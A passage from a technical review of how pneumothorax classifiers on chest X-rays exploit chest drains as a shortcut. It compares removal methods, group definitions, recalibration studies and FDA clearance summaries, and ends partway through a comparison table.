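Developers who find that a classifier relies on the drain usually try to stop it from doing so. They can delete the drain from the image, erase it from the model's internal representation (the numbers a network computes from an image before scoring it), balance the training data so that the drain no longer predicts the label, or correct the score afterwards. People call all four methods "removing" the shortcut, but they leave different amounts of information about treatment. Deletion and erasure are meant to stop the model from detecting the drain. A model trained on balanced data may still detect it, but doing so no longer helps it predict the label. Correcting the score requires knowing whether the patient has a drain.

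### Editing the image

Two studies show how chest X-rays can be edited, although neither deletes drains. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed the pneumothorax and kept the drain, to test whether a classifier would detect the change. They trained an image generator on 487,680 chest X-rays and applied it to images from CANDID-PTX, which come with outlines of both the pneumothorax and the drain. The generator painted normal-looking lung inside the pneumothorax outline and was prevented from changing anything inside the drain outline. This produced 628 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set.

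A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was right on 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, still reporting a pneumothorax in the other 82% or so. A second classifier scored 93.7% and 81.7%, which suggests that most of the edits were convincing. It had been trained to outline drains as well as pneumothoraces, so a model can locate a drain precisely without reporting a pneumothorax because of it. The drain outlines may not explain its better result, though, because it also had different training images, and outlines of the pneumothorax had already seemed to help in Munich.

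Image generators, like classifiers, can learn the correlation between drains and pneumothorax. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an older editing method to remove a pneumothorax, the drain could disappear too. A generator used to delete a drain might also remove the pneumothorax, leaving a normal-looking image labelled "pneumothorax".

In *MaskMedPaint*, Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) protect the region that matters for the diagnosis, repaint everything around it in the style of another collection, and train on the original and repainted images together. In their chest X-ray test, with MIMIC-CXR as the original collection and ChestX-ray14 as the new one, the AUC on the new collection rose from 0.490 to 0.546, still close to guessing. The visible changes were in features such as contrast and text markers. A drain would be harder to handle this way because it often crosses the lung, so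 protecting the lung would also protect much of the drain.

### Erasing the drain inside the model

Fel and colleagues distinguish between what a representation contains and what the final score relies on. A model that screens job applications might represent an applicant's gender without using it to make a decision. In their CheXpert experiment, erasing the drain and penalising reliance on it each closed most of the accuracy gap with balanced training. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether the model still represents the drain, which matters if the hospital later wants to know which of the flagged patients already have one.

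Erasure can also be incomplete. Fel and colleagues tested standard erasure methods on bird photographs in which the background was the misleading cue. The methods could hide the background from a simple detector but not from a more flexible one. On the X-rays, erasing a set of eight directions worked better than erasing a single "drain" direction, perhaps partly because drains vary in side, position and angle.

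Successfully erasing the drain from a model's representation can itself cause errors. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, discuss models whose representations don't reveal patients' age, sex or race, but the mathematics applies to any two groups, such as patients with and without drains. If the representation is statistically the same in both groups, the model must flag the same share of patients in each. They cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in disease prevalence between them.

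In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, the prevalence of pneumothorax was 29.6% with a drain and 1.2% without. If a model flags the same share of images in both groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 28 percentage points. Suppose it flags 1.2% of each group and makes no avoidable mistakes. It would flag 16 of the 1,350 images with a drain and miss the other 384 pneumothoraces in that group. If it flagged 29.6% of each group instead, it would raise more than 2,400 false alarms among patients without a drain.

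A weaker requirement is that the groups look the same only among patients with the same label. The model can then flag more people in one group than in the other. Petersen and colleagues still object, because a label such as "pneumothorax" covers both mild and severe cases. If the mix differs between groups, matching the groups makes a mild case in one look like a more severe case in the other. This might not matter much in Munich, where pneumothoraces with and without drains were about the same size, but it could at a hospital that drains only large ones.

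Their paper is also about fairness, but that part of the argument doesn't carry over to drains. There are moral reasons to worry about a model that treats patients differently because of their race, but no similar reason to stop a model from detecting a drain.

### Balancing the training data

If drains are equally common in images with and without a pneumothorax, the drain alone no longer predicts the label. The coding agent in the study by Zhao and colleagues balanced its training images in this way, among other changes. Balancing requires enough examples of the rare combinations of drain and label, and a person or a tool to mark which images contain drains.

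In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) describe a method that needs only a small set of clean images. They trained a "teacher" network on 20% of their CheXpert images, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and a "student" network on the rest. The student's images contained an artificial cue that correlated with pneumothorax, either a small square or faint noise. The student learned from the labels and also had to match the teacher's predictions at several depths of the network.

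When the square appeared in a fixed place on every positive training image, ordinary training produced a model that relied entirely on the square. Its sensitivity was 100 percentage points higher on test images that fitted the correlation than on those that broke it. Training with the teacher reduced the gap to 8 points and gave an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.533 for ordinary training and 0.755 for a model that had never seen the squares in training. When the student matched only the teacher's final prediction, the gap was 66 points. Noise was harder to deal with, and left a gap of 38 points even with the full method.

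We can learn little from these results about what a model loses by ignoring a drain. A painted square contains no information about the patient, so ignoring it can only help. The CheXpert images, including those used to train the teacher, presumably still contained real drains, so a student could match the "clean" model and still rely on them. Boland and colleagues advise first removing the most obvious cues, such as treatment devices, from the teacher's images. This seems wise, since a fixed square in just 5% of the teacher's positive images noticeably weakened the method.

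### Correcting the score

Kina and Petersen start from calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the images it scores at 0.30 show a pneumothorax. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model within each group it can recognise. If 29.6% of the training images with a drain and 1.2% of those without one are positive, the model's average scores for the two groups will end up close to those figures. On this account, we should expect a shortcut from a model that has correctly learned how common the disease is in each group.

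If we then test the model on images where half of each group is positive, its scores will be too high for patients with a drain and too low for those without.

The proposed remedy is to rebase both groups to the same prevalence. If r is the original score, p the prevalence in the patient's group and q the common prevalence, then:

rebased score = (q/p) × r / [(q/p) × r + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) × (1 − r)]

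The formula is easier to follow in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. It divides the odds given by the score by the odds for the group, then multiplies by the odds for the common prevalence.

Suppose two patients, one with a drain and one without, both score 0.30, which gives odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. We rebase both scores to 50%, where the common odds are 1.

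- With a drain, the group's odds are 0.296/0.704 = 0.42. Dividing 0.43 by 0.42 gives about 1.02, which is a rebased score of about 0.50.
- Without a drain, the group's odds are 0.012/0.988 = 0.012. Dividing gives about 35, which is a rebased score of 0.97.

The model got almost no information from the first patient's lungs, because it would predict about 0.30 for anyone with a drain. The second patient's prediction started from 1.2%, so the lungs must have contained strong evidence to raise it to 0.30.

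| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rebased to a prevalence of 50% | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Rebased to a prevalence of 5% | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The original and rebased scores can both be right. If the model is calibrated, 30% of patients like each of these two have a pneumothorax, and a researcher counting cases in the archive should use that number. The rebased score is for comparing the evidence in the lungs, apart from what the drain suggests. Telling a doctor that the second patient has a 97% chance of a pneumothorax would be a mistake, since 70% of such patients don't have one. The 0.97 depends on the choice of 50%, as the last row of the table shows, but the order of the patients doesn't.

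The chance of an untreated pneumothorax is 30% for the patient without a drain and close to zero for the patient with one, unless the drain is there for something else. Neither score gives this chance. Rebasing puts these two patients in the right order for a hospital looking for untreated cases, but not reliably. A patient with a drain and an original score of 0.95 would have a rebased score of 0.98 and go ahead of both.

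### What happened when they tried it

Kina and Petersen built training sets from CheXpert and SIIM-ACR in which 75% of the positive images had a drain and 75% of the negative images didn't. They trained an ordinary network, DenseNet-121, on each. On CheXpert they also trained small classifiers on top of two unchanged large medical image models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. They then recalibrated the scores separately for images with and without drains, using validation images weighted so that positives and negatives counted equally. This recalibration fits a curve to each group instead of applying the formula directly, so it can also correct other calibration errors.

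The table gives two AUCs, each averaged over ten training runs. The aligned AUC compares pneumothoraces with drains against clear images without drains, and the misaligned AUC compares pneumothoraces without drains against clear images with drains.

| Model and data | Aligned AUC, before → after | Misaligned AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
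| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

The first row shows a large improvement from 0.23, which is far worse than guessing. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network still contained evidence from the lung and that the fault was in its final classification step. But much of that evidence must have been present even in the final score, because a correction of this kind moves everyone in a group up or down together. It can change how patients with drains rank against patients without them, but not the order within either group.

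In the same row, however, the aligned AUC fell by 0.265. Aligned comparisons are the most common kind in data like the training set, where 56% of positive-negative pairs are aligned (0.75 × 0.75) and only 6% are misaligned (0.25 × 0.25). In the remaining pairs, both cases have the same drain status, and the AUC for these pairs doesn't change. The overall AUC on such data would therefore fall by about 0.12, even though the model had become much better at finding undrained cases.

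After correction, the misaligned AUC was well above the aligned one for MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. The correction may have gone too far, so that the models now favour patients without a drain. The undrained pneumothoraces in the test set could also have been easier to see. Zhao and colleagues' classifier was similarly more sensitive for patients without drains than for those with them.

Kina and Petersen also tried a training penalty that pushes the average score for patients with a drain towards the average for those without, separately among positives and negatives. One version of the penalty gave the best balance between the two AUCs on MedImageInsight (0.77 and 0.89), but recalibrating that model afterwards made the balance slightly worse, which they don't explain.

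Each test set had only 100 images, so every AUC compares 25 positives with 25 negatives. For an AUC of 0.73, the margin of error is roughly 0.14 either way. That margin is too small to explain the jump from 0.23, but the smaller differences between methods could easily be noise.

The drain labels are another weakness. On CheXpert they came from a detector with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. The detector was trained on non-expert labels from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, which cover only images with a pneumothorax. To limit errors, Kina and Petersen kept only the images where the detector was most confident, but a hospital can't exclude patients because the detector is less confident about their images.

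This would matter in use, because the correction depends on knowing whether each new patient has a drain. If the detector missed the drain in the patient who scored 0.30, the rebased score would be 0.97 instead of 0.50. So the method uses the drain to work out how much to adjust the score, rather than making the model ignore it.

### The case for keeping the information

If treatment practice is stable, the presence of a drain changes the chance that a pneumothorax is present. Suppose an X-ray shows a faint line that is five times as common in images with a pneumothorax as in those without. In the archive of 10,000, the chance of a pneumothorax is then 68% if the patient also has a drain and 6% if not. A model that can't use the drain must assign 21% to both. This is a loss for a researcher who wants to count the pneumothoraces in the archive, and it is largest when the lung is hard to read.

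The untreated and action targets need the information even when the lung is perfectly clear, since neither can be judged from the lung alone.

The argument for removal is strongest when practice changes. Suppose doctors start to observe more patients or draw the air out with a needle, so that the number of pneumothoraces with a drain falls from 400 to 100 out of 500. The number of other drains stays at 950. The table shows how this changes the chance of a pneumothorax for patients with the same faint line.

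| | True chance, old practice | True chance, new practice | Old model that uses the drain | Old model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 68% | 34% | 68% | 21% |
| Without a drain | 6% | 19% | 6% | 21% |

The model that uses the drain is exactly right under the old practice. After the practice changes, its risk estimate is 34 points too high for patients with a drain and less than a third of the true risk for those without one. The model that ignores the drain is never exactly right, but it is closer for both groups after the change. Ignoring the drain therefore gives up some accuracy under the old practice to reduce the error if practice changes. How useful that is depends on how likely the change is and how soon the hospital would notice it.

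### Patients nobody has noticed

Making a model ignore the drain also has an advantage when practice is stable. A model that uses the drain needs much more evidence from the lung to flag a patient without one, and these are the patients who most need an alert. To bring the chance of a pneumothorax up to 50%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 2.4 if there is a drain and by more than 80 if there isn't.

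Someone who wants to keep the information can reply that the mistake was to use one threshold for everyone, and that the hospital should set different thresholds for patients with and without a drain. An alert at 0.10 for patients without a drain and 0.79 for those with one would flag the same people as a threshold of 0.90 on the scores rebased to 50%. The hospital could set the threshold for patients without a drain even lower, because missing a pneumothorax that clinicians haven't already noticed does more harm.

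That reply works if the hospital can detect drains reliably and the 1.2% is correct. But the 1.2% may well be too low, because labels taken from reports leave out the pneumothoraces that radiologists missed, and most of those will be in patients without a drain. A model trained on these labels would underestimate how often such patients have a pneumothorax. Better labels would fix this, but without them there is good reason to distrust what the model has learned from the absence of a drain.

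### Relearning what the drain means

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose a way to use an unreliable cue at a new hospital without any labels from that hospital. They start with a model that uses only stable evidence, whose relationship with the label is the same everywhere. Here that would be the appearance of the lung. The model's predictions serve as rough labels for the new hospital's images, and a second model learns from them how the drain relates to the label there. The method then corrects for errors in the rough labels and combines the two models' predictions.

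We can try a simplified version on the invented Hospital B, where 5% of X-rays show a pneumothorax and the true chance is 30% with a drain and 3.2% without. Suppose a lung-only model catches 80% of pneumothoraces and wrongly flags 5% of other images. It would flag 27.2% of the images with a drain and 7.4% of those without. Since we know the model's error rates, we can subtract 5% from each figure and divide by 0.75 (80% minus 5%). This recovers the true chances with and without a drain, 30% and 3.2%, without anyone labelling an image at Hospital B.

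The proof by Eastwood and colleagues requires the stable and unstable evidence to be independent given the true label. Among X-rays with the same true label, the lung-only model must therefore make mistakes equally often with and without a drain. That is doubtful, because tubing can look like the edge of a lung, and a lung that has just re-expanded may not look like one that never collapsed. If the model wrongly flagged 15% rather than 5% of the clear images with a drain, the same calculation would give 39% instead of 30%. A given lung appearance must also indicate the same probability of pneumothorax at both hospitals, and it won't if pneumothorax is much more common at one of them.

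Even if all this held, the second model would learn only what a drain indicates about whether a pneumothorax is present. The rough labels come from the lung alone, so they can't show whether anyone has treated the pneumothorax.

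## How should groups be defined once treatment status matters?

Methods that stop a model from relying on the drain often start by sorting the training images into groups, usually one for each combination of label (pneumothorax or not) and cue (drain or not). Developers then train the model to improve on its worst group, or report its accuracy on that group. In doing so, they take the label as given. If the label changes from "pneumothorax" to "untreated pneumothorax", the same method can favour the opposite model.

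### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss penalises each wrong or uncertain prediction. In the invented archive of 10,000 X-rays, 8,550 images show neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, and only 100 show a pneumothorax without a drain. A model could fail on all 100 with little effect on its average loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train for the worst group instead:

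θ* = arg min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, g for a group, n_g for the number of training images in that group, and ℓ for the loss on image x_i with label y_i. We compute the average loss in each group and look for the model that makes the largest of these averages as small as possible. The training algorithm does this by keeping a weight for each group and raising it when the group's loss is high, so later updates concentrate on that group. Developers need to know the group of every training image, but unlike score correction by group, the finished model doesn't need to know the group of a new patient.

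One of their tests used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the birds had the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

The new objective wasn't enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, leaving no group with a high loss to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty that prevents a perfect fit. With this penalty, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% under the new objective and 21.3% under ordinary training.

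Artifacts in medical images have been mentioned as a possible use for sorting images by label and cue. *SpurCon* (2026) sorts CheXpert images this way, using predicted cue labels for training and true ones for testing.

### One group empties

When the target is untreated pneumothorax, the 400 treated pneumothoraces in the archive become negatives. If every drain in those images is there for the pneumothorax, the group "positive with drain" is empty. It has no average loss, so the maximum runs over only the other three groups.

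Under the presence target, a model that relies on the drain does badly in the two misaligned groups, so training discourages this. Under the untreated target, every training image with a drain is labelled "no", so a model can learn that a drain always means "no" without increasing its loss in any group.

Some evaluation scores also can't be computed under this target. Kina and Petersen tune their models on the harmonic mean of the aligned and misaligned AUCs, which drops sharply if either is low. The aligned AUC requires positive images with drains, and this target has none.

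### Model A and Model B

Suppose Model A detects 85% of pneumothoraces and correctly labels 90% of images without a pneumothorax as negative, whether or not there is a drain. Model B gives the same answers, except that it labels every image with a drain as negative. The table shows how often each model is right.

| Images | Number | A, presence target | B, presence target | A, untreated target | B, untreated target |
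|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 400 | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 950 | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 8,550 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Worst group** | | **85%** | **0%** | **15%** | **85%** |

Model A scores 85 points higher than the other model under the presence target and 70 points lower under the untreated target, though neither model has changed. Only the first row differs between the targets. Model A flags 340 of the 400 treated patients, and these flags are correct under the presence target but wrong under the untreated target.

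The 15% also depends on keeping the treated pneumothoraces in a group of their own. Following the recipe literally would mean defining groups by the new label and the presence of a drain, which puts the treated pneumothoraces in one group of 1,350 negatives with drains. Model A is right on 915 of these, or 68%. At a hospital where only 5% of the images with drains showed a pneumothorax, it would be right on 86% of this group. Its worst group would then be the untreated pneumothoraces, at 85%, and the two models would tie even though Model A would still flag most of the treated patients.

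It is therefore safer to define the groups by what is in the image (air or no air, drain or no drain) and use the target only to decide the correct answer for each group. Treated pneumothoraces then remain a separate group even when they no longer count as positives.

Automating the search for cues still requires choosing a target. Fel and colleagues instructed their language model to look for features that weren't evidence of pneumothorax. If the target were untreated pneumothorax, the instruction would have to be different, because a drain is evidence about treatment.

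### What the drain is for

Model B's 85% depends on every drain treating the pneumothorax in the image. Suppose 10 of the 400 patients have a drain for fluid on one side and a new pneumothorax on the other, as in the earlier example. The new pneumothorax is untreated, so the "positive with drain" group is no longer empty. Model B misses all 10, and its worst-group accuracy falls from 85% to 0%. Model A detects 85% of them but still flags most of the 390 treated patients, so its worst-group accuracy stays at 15%. These 10 images out of 10,000 reverse the ranking again.

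Labelling each side of the chest separately would help. A patient with a fluid drain on the left and a pneumothorax on the right would then count as two ordinary cases: a left side with a drain and no pneumothorax, and a right side with a pneumothorax and no drain. The only patients still hard to group would be those whose pneumothorax is on the same side as a drain placed for another reason. For them, annotators would have to find out why the drain was placed, probably from the report or the patient's record.

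Labelling whether a drain is working is harder still. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah et al., 2023) tested a commercial system on central venous catheters, feeding tubes and breathing tubes. The system detected each kind with an AUC above 0.99, but its AUCs for judging whether the position was satisfactory were only 0.86 to 0.91. The study didn't cover chest drains, though there is little reason to expect their position to be easier to judge.

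### Separate labels for the finding and the device

A simpler change is to label pneumothorax and chest drain separately and have the model predict both. The hospital can then combine the two predictions to suit its purpose without training a new model.

*RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) did this for 19 concepts that two radiologists chose. A language model read the reports of 203,602 examinations at a Munich hospital and extracted a label and the relevant words for each concept. The words often include details that a yes-or-no label omits, such as the side, the extent or the radiologist's doubt. The resulting system detected drains with an AUC of 0.955 on the hospital's images and pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.973 on images from Stanford.

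A system trained with separate labels for pneumothorax and drains may still use the same evidence for both. When Drexel and colleagues mapped which parts of the image influenced the system, the most strongly highlighted point fell inside the marked pneumothorax in only 10% of the Stanford cases (confidence interval 0% to 30%). Such maps are a rough guide, especially for a thin rim of air, but they give no assurance that the pneumothorax answer is based on the lung. Combining the two answers carelessly is also a problem, because counting only "pneumothorax yes, drain no" as positive reproduces Model B's rule.

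Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call a broader version of this idea schema completion. Before testing, someone lists the subclasses that matter and labels them in the test data to measure performance on each one separately. A professional body could agree on the list, and nobody has to relabel the much larger training set. But the list includes only the subclasses that someone thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem by looking through a model's errors. They also warn that new treatments can make a list out of date, as a shift from drains to needle aspiration would.

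### A system trained on 124 findings

The best evidence for detailed labels comes from Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested it on 2,557 chest X-ray studies from Australia and the United States. Three specialist radiologists labelled each study and could consult the patient's earlier and later images.

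| | AUC, all studies | AUC, studies without a drain | Cases, all studies | Cases without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pneumothorax | 0.981 | 0.986 | 166 | 65 |
| Tension pneumothorax | 0.997 | 0.998 | 49 | 39 |

Unlike CheXNet, the system did no worse on cases without drains. For simple pneumothorax, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.002 worse to 0.011 better, well within the 0.05 threshold that Seah and colleagues had set for clinical importance. Even with only 65 cases, a loss as large as CheXNet's would very likely have been detected.

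The company, Annalise.ai, funded the study, and nine of the 11 authors worked for it or were on secondment to it. One of the other two was Oakden-Rayner, who had reported the original problem. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and Seah and colleagues call for tests elsewhere.

The figures without drains also exclude patients who have a drain and no pneumothorax, because the team removed every study with a drain. The figures show that the system finds undrained pneumothoraces among undrained controls, but not how it ranks them against drained patients without a pneumothorax, the comparison on which CheXNet failed in Munich. From the published counts, pairs of this second kind make up only about 3% of all positive-negative pairs for simple pneumothorax, so the AUC on them could be close to 0.5 and the overall AUC could still be 0.981. Nothing in the paper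 suggests that the AUC on these pairs was that low, but the results don't rule it out.

It's also unclear whether the 124 labels explain the model's performance, because Seah and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with fewer labels. They point out that the largest drop, to 0.968 for simple pneumothorax, was in patients who weren't upright, and that patient position was the only one of their subgroup categories missing from the training labels. But they acknowledge that air is also harder to see when a patient is lying down.

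### Splitting by size

Grouping by size takes almost no extra work when annotators have already outlined the pneumothorax. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts 432 positive SIIM-ACR images into three equal groups by outlined area. Even in the group with the largest areas, the pneumothorax covers only 1.2% to 7.2% of the image.

A model's performance can depend on the combination of pneumothorax size and whether a chest tube is present. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports testing several large medical image models on small pneumothoraces by training simple classifiers on each model's unchanged output. Most did well when the image showed a chest tube, but none did better than guessing when it didn't. A single score for all small pneumothoraces would have hidden this failure.

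The same study also tested how well the models could outline the air. After further training, the best model's overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.308 without a tube and 0.248 with one. If air had been easier to see in the images with tubes, the outlines should have been better there too, so the tube itself is the more likely reason for the good classification scores.

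Finer groups soon become very small. Three sizes (none, small, large) and three kinds of drain (none, for air, for something else) already make nine groups for each side of the chest. Training with many small groups seems to do little harm. Sagawa and colleagues tried 64 groups when training models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the misleading cue. They replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the right groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

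Small groups are more of a problem for scoring. A model with a true accuracy of 85% will get seven or fewer images right in a group of 10 about 18% of the time. With nine such groups, at least one will score that low about 83% of the time, so the worst-group score mostly reflects chance. The harmonic mean that Kina and Petersen use is less affected because it uses all the data. Reporting each group's size and margin of error would also help.

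### Men, women and drains

Groups defined by information already in a dataset, such as age and sex, can miss the cause of a problem. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) examined why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women. On ChestX-ray14, the classifiers did better on men even after training only on images of women. On CheXpert, they did better on women. Cropping off the lower two fifths of every image, to test whether breast tissue obscuring the lungs was the cause, didn't close the gap.

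Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced much of the gap to drains. They clustered images by the classifier's internal features and found that the clusters with the best and worst predictions differed in how often a drain appeared. The classifier was also more confident of a pneumothorax when there was a drain, both in patients who had the condition and in those who didn't. This was true for both sexes and in both datasets.

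Drains weren't equally common in men and women:

| Images with a drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures could explain why the gap changes direction. In ChestX-ray14, men with a pneumothorax are more likely than women with one to have a drain that reveals it, while in CheXpert, men without a pneumothorax are more likely than women without one to have a drain that could cause a false alarm. A program that only detected drains would have an AUC of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women on CheXpert, even without using the patient's sex.

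Olesen and colleagues then tested the explanation on CheXpert. When they kept the natural prevalence of drains in each sex, AUC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When they made drains equally common in both, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). That doesn't prove the gap was zero, and the clusters also differed in patients' other diseases. Most of the drain labels came from non-experts, who had discarded some of the images they disagreed about. Still, unlike breast tissue, drains account for both the gap and its reversal.

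Someone who saw the original gap might have balanced the training data by sex. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested what happens in a situation modelled on this one. They built four datasets in which an artifact usually matched the label, but more often in one subgroup of people or items than in the other. In the chest X-ray dataset, the label was fluid around the lung, the artifact was a pacemaker and the subgroups were men and women. They trained models with different groupings and tested them on data where the artifact was unrelated to the label. The table averages results across the four datasets and two training methods, one of which is the worst-group objective.

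| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-off subgroup | Gap between subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Subgroup (such as sex) | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Artifact and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Artifact, label and subgroup | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by sex didn't help because giving women's images more weight leaves the link between artifact and label just as strong among women. Grouping by artifact and label weakens that link for everyone. Developers should still report results for men and women separately, because otherwise no one would notice the gap, but training may need different groups. The group labels don't have to be perfect. Results began to worsen once more than 10% of them were wrong, but remained better than with ordinary training, which is encouraging for anyone relying on an automatic drain detector to assign them.

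This advice fits the presence target better than the untreated target. Alloula and colleagues attribute their results to how closely each grouping can make the training data match a test set where artifact and label are unrelated. No such test set exists for untreated pneumothorax, because a pneumothorax with a drain treating it is negative by definition.

### Counting the harm

The worst-group objective treats every group's errors as equally bad. A 15% error rate on untreated pneumothoraces counts the same as a 15% error rate on healthy lungs, although a missed pneumothorax could kill the patient and a false alarm takes up some of a radiologist's time. Tang and colleagues similarly consider it worse to pass a badly placed tube than to question a well-placed one.

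One remedy is to multiply each group's loss by a weight for harm before taking the maximum. Another is to add up the expected harm over all patients, which also accounts for group size. We can do this for Models A and B with the action target, assuming as before that 40 of the 400 drained pneumothoraces and 60 of the 100 undrained ones call for a change in care.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
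| Patients who need action but get no alert | 15 | 49 |
| Alerts for patients who need no action | 1,290 | 889 |

Model A finds 34 more of the patients who need action, but it also raises 401 more unnecessary alerts. It is the better choice if missing one such patient is worse than about 12 unnecessary alerts, which most clinicians would probably accept. If drains fail less often, so that only 8 of the 400 need action, missing one patient would have to be worse than about 63 unnecessary alerts. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its own drains fail before choosing between the two models.

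## What does the choice of target change in hospital use?

When a hospital buys a pneumothorax detector, the manufacturer has already chosen the target. In the United States, many of these products are triage software, which flags suspicious X-rays so that radiologists can read them sooner. Part of the manufacturer's choice is public there, because manufacturers apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for clearance and the agency publishes a summary of each application with the intended use and the main test results.

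### What cleared products are meant to find

According to the FDA (2024) summary, VUNO's software looks for "suspected critical findings (pleural effusion and/or pneumothorax)". Pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. The FDA summary for Qure.ai's qXR-PTX-PE has the same wording, and the one for Milvue's SmartChest has "suspected pleural effusion and/or pneumothorax".

Some products target only pneumothoraces above a minimum size. According to FDA documents republished by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, RADLogics' software targets a "moderate to large sized pneumothorax" on X-rays from the acute setting (*AIMI-Triage CXR PTX*), and Riverain's product targets "a pneumothorax 5 mm or larger" (*ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax*). The Annalise.ai product has two targets, pneumothorax and tension pneumothorax (*Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax*).

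SmartChest attaches the words "SUSPECTED PNEUMOTHORAX" to any image in which it detects a pneumothorax, so "suspected" describes the software's finding. The word therefore doesn't exclude patients with a drain, even though their doctors usually know about the pneumothorax already. In all six summaries, radiologists determined the correct answers by whether the image showed a pneumothorax, which is the presence target.

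| Product and year of clearance | Images in the pneumothorax test | Subgroups with reported results | Mention of drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADLogics, 2020 | 300 | Image source, scanner resolution | None |
| Annalise.ai, 2022 | 949 | None | None; "clinical confounders" not named |
| Riverain, 2022 | 1,138 | None | None |
| Qure.ai, 2023 | 613 | Sex, age | None; "presence of hardware" |
| Milvue, 2024 | 300 | None | None |
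| VUNO, 2024 | 716 | Sex, age, view, dataset, scanner maker | None; "presence of hardware" |

None of the six summaries mentions drains in the intended use, the exclusions or the subgroup results. Two use the word "hardware", which could include drains but also pacemakers and other devices, and neither gives a count or a separate result for it. Riverain took most of its test images from the MIMIC-CXR collection and listed how many showed each of ten other conditions. All ten are CheXpert categories, but the list leaves out "Support Devices", the category that covers drains.

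These summaries are short, and a company may have tested drained patients separately without publishing the result. FDA rules for this type of software require enough test cases from important subsets, including those defined by "clinically relevant confounders", and require the product's labelling to include results by relevant confounder. So a hospital could reasonably ask a vendor for results by drain status. Some companies do report results by features of the disease. Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System*, for example, records consistent performance across sizes and locations of pneumothorax.

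High overall scores can't replace that information. The FDA expects an AUC above 0.95 for this type of product. If 80% of the positive test images showed a drain and a product scored 0.99 on those, it could reach 0.95 overall with an AUC of 0.79 on the positive images without a drain. RADLogics' software had an AUC of 0.987 on images from the US National Institutes of Health and 0.949 on images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The NIH images presumably came from ChestX-ray14, where drains are common. That might explain some of the difference, but so might many other things.

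Riverain's training method should make its model less likely to rely on chest drains. The company made its positive training images by digitally inserting artificial pneumothoraces into X-rays that had none. Drains would then be about as common in the positives as in the negatives they came from, so they wouldn't help the model predict the label. Riverain doesn't present the method as a protection against drains. Its stated aim was to stop the software from learning "spurious information", and its examples were age, gender and ethnicity.

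### Filtering alerts by the tube

Graf and colleagues built treatment status into the task. Their IBM system detects pneumothorax with one part and chest tubes with another. The pneumothorax part combines three models. Model A classifies an image cropped to the lungs, Model B classifies four patches from the top and bottom of the lungs, and Model C outlines the air. They compared these with three earlier systems on the 1,962 images with radiologist-checked labels.

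| System | AUC, all images | AUC, no tubes | AUC, only tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.914 |
| Sze-To and Wang | 0.844 | 0.787 | 0.858 |
| Google | 0.940 | 0.890 | not given |
| A: cropped lungs | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
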